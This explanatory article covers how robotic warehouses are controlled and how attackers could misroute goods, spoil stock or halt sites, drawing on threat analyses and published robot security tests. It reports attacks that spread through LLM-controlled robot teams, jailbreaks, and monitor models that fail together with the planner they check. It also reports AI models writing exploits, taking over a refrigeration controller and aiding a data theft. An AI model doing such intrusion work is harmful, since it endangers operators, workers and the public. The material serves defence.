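# Cyberattacks on warehouse robots and how operators keep goods moving

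## How a robotic warehouse is controlled

In a robotic warehouse, machines do much of the lifting and carrying, and software sends them instructions over a network. The top layer of software keeps the records of stock and orders, the layer below turns each order into jobs for particular machines, and each machine has its own controls. People still do the many tasks that the machines cannot.

These robots are now common. In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold worldwide in 2025. That was 21% more than the year before and 47% of all the professional service robots in the count. Some of them work outside warehouses, since the category also covers delivery, but in its report on 2024 IFR named indoor transport away from the public as the category's most important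 use.

The count comes from 238 suppliers. IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry, and the sample changes every year. The earlier report gave 102,900 units for 2024. A 21% rise from that would be about 124,500, so the two reports evidently use different baselines, and IFR strongly discourages comparing them.

Amazon describes itself as the largest operator of mobile robots. It announced its millionth robot on 30 June 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025), and operates its fleet across more than 300 facilities. GeekWire puts the company's warehouse workforce at about 1.2 million, so Amazon has roughly one robot per warehouse worker. That ratio is a poor measure of how much work the robots do because, as BTW Media points out, the million includes machines with very different jobs and degrees of independence.

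### From order to task

When a customer orders a stapler and a ream of paper to arrive in one box, the order goes first to the warehouse management system (WMS), the software that records where stock is and which orders the site must fill. According to *Software*, a guide from the warehouse automation maker Swisslog, a WMS handles receiving and storing goods, tracking inventory, grouping orders into waves for release together, and planning picking, packing and shipping. For this order, the WMS determines which stapler to use, where it is and when it must leave, but not how it gets off the shelf. Swisslog says most of these systems have no live view of the machinery and rely on control software for that step.

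The warehouse control system (WCS) turns the WMS's orders into tasks for conveyors, cranes and robots. More specialised systems work beneath it. *Build a Competitive Supply Chain Automation Strategy That Avoids Costly Mistakes*, a buyers' guide from the research firm Gartner, describes programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that drive individual devices such as a stretch of conveyor. It also describes robot fleet management, which routes mobile robots to avoid traffic jams. The fleet manager is the program that does this routing and assigns tasks to the robots.

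Some sites also use a warehouse execution system. Mecalux's *WES vs. WCS* (2025) describes the WMS as overseeing the site, the execution system as coordinating the day's work and the WCS as commanding the equipment. But *Warehouse Software*, from the trade association MHI, finds that the once clear differences between the three have blurred, so a product's label is a poor guide to which operations will stop if the product goes down.

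Some of this software can run outside the building. For an MIT study, *Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future*, Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce (2025) drew on 30 interviews, three focus groups and five site visits. They found warehouse data on local servers, private clouds and public clouds, depending on the system. Some companies ran their automation on local servers and kept traffic with head-office systems to a minimum. This approach reduces visibility across the company somewhat, but gives a site a better chance of working through an outage elsewhere, as long as it has orders to work on.

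### The machines that fetch the goods

The stapler is small and sells steadily, so it probably sits in an automated storage system, a rack or grid where machines store and fetch goods. In the grid version, plastic bins stand in stacks with no aisles between them. Robots run along the top, lift out the right bin and bring it to a port at the edge. An adviser at an integration company told the MIT team that the robots pass each other with millimetres to spare.

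Owners pay for density, but it becomes a weakness when the machines stop, because a person cannot walk in and take a bin from the middle of a stack. A retail supply-chain executive told Rodríguez García and colleagues that with most high-density systems, "when something fails, you have to stop completely and cannot operate". That is one interviewee's judgement, and a grid with good zoning may do better, but the layout supports it, since the goods inside stay out of reach until the machines run again or someone takes the system apart.

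The paper is bulkier. It sits on a movable shelf out on the floor, and a vehicle goes to get it. Two types of driverless vehicle do this sort of work:

- An automated guided vehicle (AGV) follows fixed or centrally planned routes. Amazon's Hercules drive unit behaves much like one: it keeps to a structured grid, lifts a shelf and carries it to a worker, who takes out the item.
- An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) finds its own way with a map and sensors, and can go round a pallet that someone has left in the aisle.

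A former engineer at an AMR maker told the MIT researchers that the biggest vulnerability of these machines was losing track of their position, because a lost robot goes where it should not or hits something.

Losing vehicles is easier to work around than losing a grid. When the robots stop, people can in principle walk to the shelves with a trolley, though slowly, if the aisles are wide enough and they have a list of what is where. That list comes from the WMS, so a site that has lost its vehicles but kept its records can keep working at reduced capacity. If the records are lost, there is very little for people or robots to do, even if the vehicles still work.

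Few sites rely on one type of machine. Amazon uses eight different robotics systems at its centre in Shreveport, Louisiana. *アスクルが目指すサステナブルなEC物流*, a July 2025 slide deck by 服部 (Hattori) for Japan's transport ministry, shows automation from the arriving truck to the departing one at Askul, a Japanese seller of office and household supplies. AGVs carry pallets and shelves, and automated storage, AMRs and picking robots handle the middle of the process. Packing machines adjust to the height of the contents, and sorters divide the finished boxes by direction. Work can pile up at each handover between these systems.

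### How a vehicle receives its order

The fleet manager now has to send a vehicle to the shelf with the paper. Many makers use private protocols for this, but VDA 5050, an open and voluntary protocol, lets a single fleet manager direct robots from different manufacturers. VDA, the German car industry's association, publishes it with the engineering association VDMA. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical work, lists version 3.0.0 as the current release. That version is dated March 2026. *VDA 5050 3.0.0 Is Here* (Kuehn, 2026) puts its formal adoption on 17 February, and VDA (2026) announced the release on 20 April.

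Under VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the fleet manager and the robot exchange all messages through a broker, a server that both connect to over the wireless network. A sender publishes each message under a named topic, and the broker delivers it to every subscriber to that topic. The fleet manager publishes orders under one topic and commands for immediate execution, such as "pause", under another. The robot publishes its state, which covers where it is, what it is doing and what has gone wrong.

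An order describes a route as a graph. Nodes are points on the floor, edges are the connections between them, and the message lists both in the sequence the robot must travel them. Actions, such as lifting a load, are attached to a node or an edge. A flag marks each node and edge as released or not. The robot may drive the released part, which the specification calls the base. It may not drive the rest, called the horizon, which only shows the route the fleet manager currently plans. The last released node is the decision point, where the robot must stop unless the fleet manager has released more of the route by then.

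The specification works through a small example with lettered nodes:

| Message | Released nodes (base) | Unreleased nodes (horizon) | Robot must stop at |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | f, d, g | b, h | g |
| Update 1 | g, b, h | i | h |

The update starts with g, the node where the old base ended, so the robot can check that the new piece joins the old one. If an earlier update has gone missing, the nodes do not match and the robot rejects the new one. If the robot accepts the update before reaching g, it drives through without slowing down.

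The fleet manager can change the horizon as often as needed, but it cannot change the base, which it has already released. Wireless messages can arrive late or not at all, so the fleet manager has to assume that the robot has already driven the whole base. It can send a cancel command, and the robot then tries to stop as soon as it can, but VDA treats this as unreliable for the same reason. If the connection drops, the robot finishes the base and stops.

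The length of the base is therefore a design choice. A longer base lets a vehicle keep moving smoothly through a patch of bad reception, but it also commits the vehicle to more metres of travel that nobody can reliably cancel over the network.

The robot must reject an order that is malformed, out of date, beyond its lifting height or impossible to reach from where it stands. A well-formed order to carry the wrong shelf to the right station passes these checks, because the robot has no record of what the customer bought. VDA's specification also excludes cybersecurity and leaves the protection of messages to whoever configures the broker.

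Earlier versions of the interface suited vehicles on predefined tracks. Version 3.0 adds zones for robots that navigate freely (AMRs). A zone can be off limits, one-way, or open only with the fleet manager's explicit permission. Within those rules, the robot plans its own path between waypoints and can share the plan with the fleet manager. Route planning is split between the robot and the fleet manager, which still makes the final decision in a busy aisle.

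### Who plans the traffic

VDA 5050 does not cover how the fleet manager works out a good route, which is hard once hundreds of vehicles share a floor. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the University of Southern California and Amazon Robotics, shows how conventional software handles this problem. The paper divides the floor into locations and time into steps. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring location or waits. Two robots collide if they occupy the same location at the same step, or if they swap neighbouring locations in the same step.

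Finding the best plan for everyone at once is NP-hard, which in practice means that the computing time grows out of hand as the fleet grows. So Li and colleagues plan in a rolling window. The software removes collisions only for the next *w* steps and replans every *h* steps, with *w* at least as large as *h*. Before each round it works out the least number of steps, *d*, that a robot needs to finish its present jobs:

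*d* = dist(*s*, *g*₀) + dist(*g*₀, *g*₁) + … + dist(*g*ₙ₋₁, *g*ₙ)

Here *s* is the robot's position and *g*₀ to *g*ₙ are its goals in order. If *d* is smaller than *h*, the robot could run out of work before the next round, so it gets another goal. In simulation, the method handled 1,000 robots filling 38.9% of the free locations on the map. Unlike real robots, the simulated ones carried out every plan perfectly, and the paper leaves correcting for this difference to other methods.

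Here a separate program, the task assigner, chooses the goals. For the ream of paper, it selects the shelf a robot should fetch, and other software plans the robot's route.

Foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to particular jobs, are now used to direct robot traffic. Amazon announced one called DeepFleet along with its millionth robot, to coordinate robot movement across its network. GeekWire likens it to a traffic controller built on the company's internal logistics data. Amazon estimates that DeepFleet improves robot travel by 10% (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The claimed gain is in routing and congestion. The WMS still selects the stock for each order, and each robot still controls whether it stops for a person. Because VDA 5050 does not specify the traffic logic, a robot using that interface would receive the same kind of order whether a search algorithm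 or a learned model had planned its route.

### Picking, packing and the dock

Bins and shelves arrive at picking stations, where a person or a robotic arm takes out the right item. Arms also sort finished parcels. Amazon has more than 1,000 Robin arms, which use image recognition to separate, identify and locate packages in a heap before lifting one. An arm is usually the easiest of the warehouse's robots to replace for a day, because a person can take over at the same station if there is room to stand there. Throughput will drop if the site depends on the hours the arm works.

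A person or machine packs the two items in one box and closes it, and a sorter sends it towards the right dock door. Meanwhile, reports go back up through the software. The vehicle reports to the fleet manager that it has delivered the shelf, the control software passes completed tasks to the WMS, and the WMS deducts one stapler and one ream from the stock and marks the order as shipped. If a report goes missing, the box may be on the truck while the record still shows it in the building.

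People in the warehouse pick, pack, clear jams and drive a vehicle by hand when it cannot free itself, while a few watch the whole operation on screens. Because people share the floor with heavy machines, each robot has safety functions, which are parts built to a set reliability to prevent injury whatever the ordinary software does. A common example is a laser scanner that stops the wheels when someone gets too close.

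These are easily confused with other mechanisms that make a robot stop. Under VDA 5050, a robot that leaves its permitted corridor must halt and report a critical error, but its motion control software does the checking, and VDA states that the specification is not a safety standard. This halt keeps traffic in order, but it should not be relied on to protect workers from injury.

### Safety, integrity and availability

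A robotic warehouse can fail in ways that call for quite different remedies, and three words keep them apart.

Safety, meaning that no one gets hurt, depends mainly on the safety functions, guarding and where people are allowed to walk. Other software can still reduce it. The head of innovation at a large logistics provider told Rodríguez García and colleagues about several glitches in AI-driven automation, and worried that one might happen while someone was working nearby.

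Integrity means that orders and records are correct. For example, the stapler is where the WMS lists it, and the box has the right address. A robot can operate safely and still carry the wrong goods to the wrong door. Errors in records can also start outside the robots. The MIT study cites the fashion retailer ASOS, where a WMS fault reduced the stock available to customers and cost an estimated $25 million in sales.

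Suppliers of the middle layers say these layers matter most for availability, which means keeping the site working. In Robotics 24/7's *Cimcorp reports growing customer demand for cybersecurity in distribution center automation* (2026), a product manager at the automation supplier Cimcorp calls the WCS the "operational backbone" of a distribution centre and warns that operations can quickly slow or stop without critical systems. Cimcorp has a commercial interest in this claim, but the layout of the software supports it, since automated cranes and conveyors receive no tasks without a WCS.

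Worker safety, output and accurate orders can conflict. Stopping every robot at the first unusual message protects workers but halts the site's output. Continuing with a stock list that may be wrong keeps the trucks full, but some may carry the wrong goods.

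## What threat analyses say an attacker could do

In a threat analysis, analysts use a system's design and expert knowledge of it to work out which attacks are possible, what access each requires and what harm would follow. They can do this before any attack has happened. For a robotic warehouse, they try to find which systems an attacker would have to compromise to send goods astray, ruin them or stop the site. Compromising a system means gaining the ability to read, change or block its data or commands.

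### What the experts listed

Much of the evidence on warehouses comes from the MIT study by Rodríguez García and colleagues. They held 20 interviews with prepared questions, then ten more on narrower topics such as the cybersecurity of AMRs. Because the subject is sensitive, they did not record the interviews or name the interviewees or their employers.

The researchers labelled each weakness and disruption in their first-round notes and grouped the labels. They linked a weakness to a disruption when interviewees mentioned the two together or when the technical connection was clear. They also reviewed 207 articles, including news reports and research on factories and laboratories, because work on warehouses was sometimes scarce. They identified 26 vulnerabilities and five kinds of disruption: cyberattacks, sabotage of the technology, technical failures, power and network outages, and problems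 between people and machines.

*Managing technology-related disruptions and vulnerabilities in highly automated warehouse systems* (Rodríguez-García, Kembro and colleagues, 2025), a related journal review, lists the same five disruptions as the MIT study but more vulnerabilities, 48 in all. The count depends on how finely researchers divide the weaknesses, so the higher number doesn't show that warehouses had become more dangerous. The match on the five disruptions is not independent confirmation, because three of the review's four authors also wrote the MIT study. The review attributes warehouses' growing exposure to cyberattack to their use of more technology suppliers, more complex robot networks and more cloud services, and to closer links between systems, which let an attack spread. It also finds that research covers the ways of managing these risks unevenly, and proposes 17 lines of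 further work.

The MIT team's experts disagreed about where the greatest danger lies. Some pointed to the network and the company's main software. A cybersecurity executive at a logistics provider chose physical access, because an intruder inside the building can do the most harm with the least effort. A former engineer at an AMR maker feared an attack through the supplier. They may all be right, because the easiest attack is not necessarily the most harmful.

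### Seven ways in

What an intruder can do depends on which system they reach. Each table cell lists what the attacker would have to control, then the sign most likely to reveal the attack. The entries follow from how the systems pass orders to one another, and the MIT interviews support several of them.

| Entry point | Misrouted goods | Damaged stock | Halted site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | An account that can edit orders or addresses. Sign: changes that no customer asked for | A path from office computers to cooling or machine controls. Sign: office computers contacting those controls | Enough servers or accounts to cut off the supply of orders. Sign: locked files or an empty order queue |
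| WMS | Power to rewrite stock locations, orders or addresses. Sign: mismatches with shelf counts or with the shop's copy of the order | Power to rewrite weights, expiry dates or storage rules. Sign: goods that do not match their record when someone weighs or inspects them | Power to block the system or flood it with fake orders. Sign: a frozen system or a sudden surge of orders |
| Supplier's remote access | Rights to change live data or task rules. Sign: a session outside agreed maintenance hours | Rights to change machine settings or software. Sign: settings that differ from the approved ones | Control of an update or of a service that the supplier hosts. Sign: many machines or several sites failing together |
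| Fleet manager | Power to assign tasks. Sign: the wrong shelf at the picking station | Power to alter routes or handling actions. Sign: a run of drops, knocks or late chilled loads | Power to withhold tasks or route releases. Sign: healthy robots standing idle |
| Wireless link | Ability to forge or alter messages, not just read them. Sign: a robot's report that differs from the fleet manager's log | Forged handling commands that a robot accepts. Sign: actions missing from the fleet manager's log | Ability to block the signal. Sign: robots losing contact in one area |
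| Single robot | Its software, and then only for the loads it carries. Sign: errors that follow one machine | Its driving or lifting controls. Sign: damage along one machine's route | A position that blocks other robots, or false reports that the fleet manager relies on. Sign: a queue behind one robot |
| Sensors or labels | Ability to swap labels or feed in false scans. Sign: a box whose weight or picture does not fit its label | Ability to falsify a temperature or load reading. Sign: a second instrument that disagrees | Ability to blind sensors or spoil position markers. Sign: robots stopping at the same spot |

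Halting a site generally takes the least control. An attacker who blocks the wireless signal does not need to understand any messages, because a robot that follows VDA 5050 will finish the released part of its route and stop. The security chief of a large automation supplier told the MIT team that the worst case would be an attacker overloading the software the supplier hosts for customers, which could halt work at several facilities. Misrouting takes finer control but, unlike a halt, can go on for days before anyone notices.

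The supplier usually has one channel into the warehouse, for maintenance and updates, and another out of it, for monitoring. The former AMR engineer told the MIT researchers that suppliers typically protect the inward channel well, but he still considered it the most likely route for the worst case, in which an attacker compromises the supplier and then reaches its customers. Such an attack could affect even a warehouse that manages its own passwords perfectly. One logistics executive wanted suppliers to have no access to an AI-controlled central system. The study's participants more often suggested limiting each account to its role, asking for a second proof of identity, and recording what suppliers do.

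Old equipment weakens the wireless and wired links. A senior manager at an automation supplier said its current products use no encryption because their old protocol sends only 8 bits and encryption would need 32. An intruder who reaches such a network can read the traffic, and can also forge commands if the machines don't check who sent a message.

An attacker who controls the fleet manager could damage stock without causing a crash, for example by delivering chilled food so late that it spoils. Safety functions would not prevent this because they are designed to protect people. A scanner that stops the wheels for a pedestrian does not protect a pallet of fish left in a warm aisle.

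Many of the signs in the table come from a different system than the one under attack, because an attacker who can change a system's data may also be able to change its log. The MIT study's good practices include a partial remedy, sending commands to the machines through one channel and receiving their responses through another.

### A false order, carried out perfectly

Suppose an attacker with edit access to the WMS changes the delivery address on an order for a ream of paper. The WMS passes the order to the WCS, and the fleet manager sends a vehicle to the right shelf. The order is well formed, the shelf is within reach and the load is not too heavy, so the robot accepts it. At the station, a worker scans the paper, and the scan matches the order. The packing machine prints the false address, the sorter sends the box to the door for that address, and the WMS deducts one ream from the stock.

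If an attacker changes an order in the warehouse's system, the robots can work correctly and still send the wrong goods. The warehouse's records would all agree because they come from the same false entry. Weighing the box would not reveal the error either, since its contents match the label. Comparing the order with the shop's own copy would expose the change. Otherwise, the customer would discover the error when the goods they ordered did not arrive.

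An attacker who controls only the fleet manager could make the vehicle fetch a shelf of envelopes. The worker's screen takes its instructions from the WMS and would still show paper, so the worker would notice the mistake within seconds. A false task is easier to catch than a false record, as long as someone downstream works from a list that the attacker has not changed. The WMS is a much better target than a robot for an attacker who wants goods to go astray unnoticed.

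Two logistics providers told Rodríguez García and colleagues that they consider it a serious warning sign when a vendor offers direct access to the stock database. They want all access to go through an application, and vendors to work only on static copies. A logistics provider stores goods for many clients, so one open database could expose every client.

Sabotage through false data has a long history outside warehouses. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, a sabotage program whose core parts date from 2005. It altered the results of engineering simulations without touching machinery, and the engineers had no sign that anything was wrong.

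### How many boxes to check

Operators can look for misrouting by opening a sample of boxes and comparing them with the customers' orders. Suppose that a fault misassigns 0.5% of boxes at random and that a check always recognises a misassigned box. One check then finds nothing with probability 0.995, and *n* independent checks all find nothing with probability 0.995ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one misassigned box is

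*P* = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

With 100 checks this is about 39%, rising to 95% with 598 and 99% with 919. At a site that ships 20,000 boxes a day, 598 checks would cover 3% of the output, which is a realistic amount of work.

Real checks miss things. If a check recognises a misassigned box only with probability *s*, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.005*s*)ⁿ

For *s* = 0.8, the operator needs 748 checks to reach 95%. If the checker compares the box only with the record the attacker altered, *s* is zero and no number of checks will find anything.

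An attacker who chooses which boxes to divert can defeat the calculation by diverting very few or by avoiding the checks. If they take five boxes of phones out of the day's 20,000 boxes, the rate is 0.025%, and 598 random checks have only about a 14% chance of finding one. If staff always open the first boxes of a shift, or never open small ones, the attacker can divert boxes that staff won't open, and the chance of finding one falls to zero. If the WMS selects the sample, an attacker inside the WMS can leave the diverted boxes out.

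If a separate system randomly selects boxes to check after they are sealed, the attacker can't steer boxes away from the checks. Random checks don't help much when only five boxes are missing. For valuable goods, the operator would have to check every box and would need a list of those goods that the attacker can't edit.

### When foundation models control the robots

Some robots now use foundation models to interpret instructions, plan or move, which gives attackers new inputs to tamper with. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the security and privacy research on such robots. They coded 96 of 290 candidate papers, in a collection last updated in June 2026. They sorted the papers by where the problem begins: in the model, in the robot's chain from sensing to movement, in supporting services such as the cloud, or in governance.

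One class of attack in the review targets teams of robots. A single compromised robot, a malicious device on the network or a false status message can cause failures across a whole fleet. In the studies that Gong and colleagues cite, attacks disrupted task assignment, the merging of robots' maps, the availability of services and collision avoidance. In a warehouse, a robot that reports the wrong position could lead the fleet manager to send another vehicle into an occupied aisle. In one of the studies, researchers compromised a single robot in a team controlled by large language models, and the harmful instructions spread until several robots acted unsafely together.

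That kind of spread should be harder in a fleet that uses VDA 5050, because the robots exchange fixed-format messages with the fleet manager and have no ordinary way to persuade each other in words. A robot could still do a lot of harm if the message broker let it publish under other robots' names. A jailbreak, which is wording that gets a language model past its safety limits, also could not reach a model that plans traffic only from movement data, though it could if the model took spoken or written instructions from staff.

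The review covers several defences for robot teams. Some limit how long a faulty robot can influence the rest, and others let robots build blocklists from the misbehaviour they observe. To catch tampered models that arrive through a supplier, one study uses a second language model to compare each command with the original instruction, but this adds a substantial delay. Gong and colleagues warn that the same attack may also defeat a monitor built on the same kind of model as the planner. That would be a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables both the main system and its backup.

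These findings may not apply directly to a working warehouse, because most of the evaluations took place in simulation, on standard datasets or on a few robot types. There is also no shared benchmark, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Research on the models and on individual robots has grown faster than research on supporting services, which warehouse fleets depend on heavily.

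### What AI does to the cost of an attack

AI also helps people attack ordinary machines. Breaking into a device usually means finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that makes use of it. The security company Forescout tested AI models on both tasks in two rounds a year apart. In the first round, 55% of the models failed basic research into flaws and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In the second, every model completed the research tasks and half produced working exploits on their own. The most capable, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, needed no complex prompts, so inexperienced attackers could use them.

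The programmable logic controllers that drive conveyors and similar equipment have proved harder to attack. Forescout had already written an exploit for one controller made by WAGO, and its researchers used Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Claude confirmed the flaw and built the exploit, but Forescout's head of research told Cybersecurity Dive that it needed help to focus on what to exploit and how. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* adds that the researchers had to direct Claude to the relevant point in the code. Once it had access, Claude produced several working follow-up programs within minutes. Forescout concluded that the barrier is still high but that the cost could fall substantially.

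The cheapest reported case involves the Danfoss AK-SM 800A, a refrigeration controller used in supermarkets, cold stores and warehouses. *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*, the security company Claroty's own account, describes flaws in the device that Danfoss fixed in a software update. After attackers spoiled food in hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026, Claroty tested how quickly AI could reproduce the flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained full control of a laboratory device in 28 minutes, for about $6 of AI use, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *28 minutes et 6 dollars*.

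The $6 covers only the AI. The flaws were already public, the model had references to them and a copy of the controller's software, and the researchers stepped in when it followed a wrong lead. Known flaws are still as dangerous as new ones for the many operators who are slow to install fixes.

The test does not show that the supermarket attackers used AI. UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets* relays that experts consulted by Politico Europe thought the attackers most likely used traditional methods on devices that did not need to be online. Network Security Magazine's *Six Unpatched Danfoss Refrigeration Controller Flaws Could Allow Remote Takeover Without Login* reports that a researcher at the Dutch consultancy Midnight Blue found six further flaws in the same controller in under an hour. He worked by hand and, according to Mynavi News' *冷蔵・冷凍設備の制御装置に6件の脆弱性、認証なしで乗っ取りの恐れ*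 (2026), without AI. So the 28 minutes probably reflect a weak device as well as a capable model.

An attacker who gets in must also know how to damage the equipment. Help Net Security's article summarises a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached machinery, and those attackers stood out because they understood the equipment well enough to break it. Kaspersky's researchers described many attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". One piece of malicious software, aimed at Israeli water plants, could spread by USB stick, but the function meant to change the plant's settings only added a block of text to a file.

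How much an attacker needs to know about a warehouse depends on the goal. Stopping a site takes little knowledge of how it works, so easier break-ins lead almost directly to easier halts. Diverting particular goods means learning how the site's records, labels and dock doors fit together. AI may help with that too. According to a report by the security company Gambit, cited by Help Net Security, an unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work of stealing data from nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. It is unclear whether AI could also help an attacker use a warehouse's stock system against its owner.

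### How often any of this happens

None of these analyses can show how likely a particular warehouse is to be attacked. Rodríguez García and colleagues recorded which weaknesses experts mentioned, but experts may mention a weakness often because it causes trouble every week or because it was in the news. One company told them that cyberattacks had risen by 200% during acquisitions and mergers, but without a starting figure, this could mean going from one attack to three or from 1,000 to 3,000.

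Kaspersky's count of roughly 40 incidents covers many kinds of industrial organisations. Nobody can use it to estimate the risk to one warehouse without knowing how many sites were exposed and how many attacks went unreported.

Malicious misrouting would be especially hard to count because a diverted box looks like an ordinary picking mistake. The operator may correct the stock record, send a replacement and never look for an intruder. An absence of reports would therefore be only weak evidence that no such attack had happened.

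## Security tests on real robots

In a security test, researchers attack a real robot to find out whether a suspected weakness exists. They usually tell the maker before they publish, and the maker or a government agency then issues an advisory, a notice of which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. A successful test proves that the flaw exists in one product and version, but not that an attacker could get close enough to use it at a particular warehouse.

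### Driving hospital robots from a laboratory

Aethon's TUG robots are AMRs that carry medicines, meals and supplies around hospitals, opening doors by radio and riding the lifts alone. The system that commands them is much like a warehouse's, with one server at each hospital acting as the fleet manager. According to Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), thousands of these robots were at work in hundreds of hospitals.

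Cynerio, a company that protects hospital networks, found the flaws by chance in late 2021. A researcher working for a customer noticed odd network traffic from a lift, traced it to the robots' server and found maps of the building, the robots' status and pictures from their cameras. Cynerio then found that anyone who could reach the server over the network could command the robots without logging in. The security checks ran in the user's browser, and the server did not check the commands it received.

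The commands included driving a robot at a chosen speed, cancelling its tasks, sending it into a lift, turning off its navigation laser and opening its medicine drawers. In a warehouse, the equivalent harm would be lost goods and a stalled site. Cynerio says its researchers left most of the harmful actions untried because they were dangerous. The researchers showed that they could control the robots but did not stage a theft or a collision.

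The customer's robots were not connected to the internet, so an attacker would first have needed a way into the hospital's network. The researchers suspected that other hospitals were less careful. They found several, in the United States and elsewhere, whose servers had the same software flaws and were open to the internet, and they could control those hospitals' robots from Cynerio's laboratory.

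Cynerio reported the flaws through the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, they affected every version before 24, and CISA knew of no public attack programs for them. The US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3, passed the warning to hospitals in its *ICS Advisory* on 13 April 2022.

Aethon checked that every site had an active firewall and updated the sites to version 24. Robots at some hospitals also needed new firmware and a new operating system. Cynerio thought the robots probably could not run the security software used on office computers, so owners depended on Aethon's patches and on keeping attackers from reaching the server.

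### A mobile robot with its safeguard switched off

Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), a Danish company, makes autonomous mobile robots for logistics, factories and hospitals. In 2020 the robot security company Alias Robotics tested the MiR100 and MiR200. *Penetration Testing MiR* reports more than 100 flaws, 14 of which Alias Robotics had made public.

The most serious flaw concerned the safety controller, a separate small computer that stops the robot when its laser scanner detects something too close. The controller still had its factory password, so an attacker on the robot's internal network could reprogram it and disable the stop. The researchers did this, then drove the robot, which weighs more than 70 kg, into an object at 1.5 metres per second. The energy of that impact is

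½ × 70 × 1.5² ≈ 79 joules

or about the same as an 8 kg weight dropped from a height of one metre. A loaded robot would hit harder.

The attack did not affect the other software that uses the scanner, so the robot kept navigating normally. Staff would have seen no sign that its safeguard was off until someone needed it. The attack used a known password on a reachable network to disable a safety function, a result that few published tests have matched.

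The other demonstrations on MiR robots did less physical harm. The researchers stopped a robot mid-mission without logging in. They also copied the map it had made of the building and made its motors and sensors play tunes to prove they controlled them.

CISA and Alias rated the password flaw differently on CVSS, a common scale of severity from 0 to 10. Alias gave it 9.8, which suits a flaw that an attacker can use from anywhere. CISA's October 2021 advisory, *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, gave it 8.8 because CISA assumed that the attacker must already be on the robot's network or one next to it. For a warehouse, the assumption about access matters more than the number, because neither score reflects the site. A robot behind a strict firewall and one on an open wireless network get the same rating.

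*The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs* gives Alias Robotics' account of a disclosure that went badly. Alias reported five groups of flaws on 4 May 2020, set a deadline of 20 days instead of its usual 90, extended it twice, and published on 24 June. It says Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) had known about several of the flaws for more than six months, asked for a ten-year confidentiality agreement before it would share evidence of its fixes, and offered only minor changes to its manuals. MiR might tell the story differently, and Alias was marketing protective software for these robots at the time.

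Alias doubted that updates would solve the core problems, and MiR had not given it any at that time. When CISA published its advisory in 2021, MiR had acknowledged ten flaws in its robots and fleet software before version 2.10.2.1 and was telling customers to upgrade. An upgrade may not be enough for an old robot. Robots shipped before June 2020 came with the factory password on the safety controller, and MiR left some other protections, such as blocking start-up from a USB stick, to the firms that install the robots. Owners should ask the installer whether anyone ever changed these settings.

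### Newer flaws in warehouse robots and fleet software

Lockheed Martin's red team, a group that attacks systems to test them, later found more flaws in MiR's products. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *MSA-16* (2024), anyone with a user account could make the robots or the fleet software run commands of their choice on the underlying computer. The company's *MSA-13* describes a related flaw that let logged-in users copy files from the robots. Software version 3.0.0 fixes both.

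The fleet software flaw is more worrying for a warehouse because one program assigns tasks to many vehicles. Exploiting it also requires a valid account, which an attacker could get through a careless employee or a stolen password. The advisory from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR) does not describe anyone using the flaw to redirect a fleet. For customers who can't upgrade immediately, MiR recommends a separate network with strict firewall rules and better-protected accounts.

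Some weaknesses come from general-purpose software inside the robot. Two of the ten flaws in CISA's 2021 advisory were in Linux, the operating system on robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), and had catalogue numbers from 2017. In November 2026 MiR was investigating two more inherited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to the company's *Security Advisories*, these flaws let an attacker run code remotely, and MiR will assess their effect on its products. Until it publishes that assessment, operators can't tell whether their robots are at risk.

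Alias Robotics' *AMR1 Case Study* examines an autonomous mobile robot without naming its maker. The robot is widely used in warehousing, car making and food production, and connects to the customer's warehouse management system. Alias identified four ways in: a USB port, two wireless links and a wired one. From there, an attacker might plant malicious software, intercept wireless messages, get into the web page that controls the robot or take over parts of its software. Alias inferred these attacks from the robot's design and left testing as the next step, so the study doesn't show that any of them work.

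An outside laboratory can buy a mobile robot and test it, but a storage grid is much harder to test because it fills a building and needs its own control software. Published tests therefore probably reflect which machines researchers can get hold of more than which are most vulnerable.

### Ransomware on a robotic arm

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who led the technical side of Alias's work on MiR, also took part in a ransomware demonstration. His doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), describes the program, Akerbeltz, which targeted the UR3, an arm that Universal Robots built to work beside people. Akerbeltz took over the arm's control screen, displayed a message on top of it and disabled most of the arm's functions.

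An attacker would first have to get the program onto the arm's controller. Workers could cover for one disabled arm, but it would stay unusable until someone restored its software. Losing every arm at a site at once would be far more expensive. That could happen if the arms all shared a flaw and a network, but the demonstration involved only one arm.

The thesis also examines the hardware of a newer model, the UR3e, but the ransomware demonstration was on the older UR3. The demonstration showed that ransomware can make an arm unusable, but not whether newer arms or UR3s with updated software are vulnerable. Only Universal Robots can confirm which flaws it has fixed in each version.

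Mayoral-Vilches also reports an internet search for systems using DDS, a messaging standard that many robots rely on. The search turned up exposed systems in 34 countries, some with known flaws. Other industries use DDS too, so the systems found aren't necessarily robots, but the result suggests that the hospitals with exposed servers were not an exception.

### Robots that can attack their neighbours

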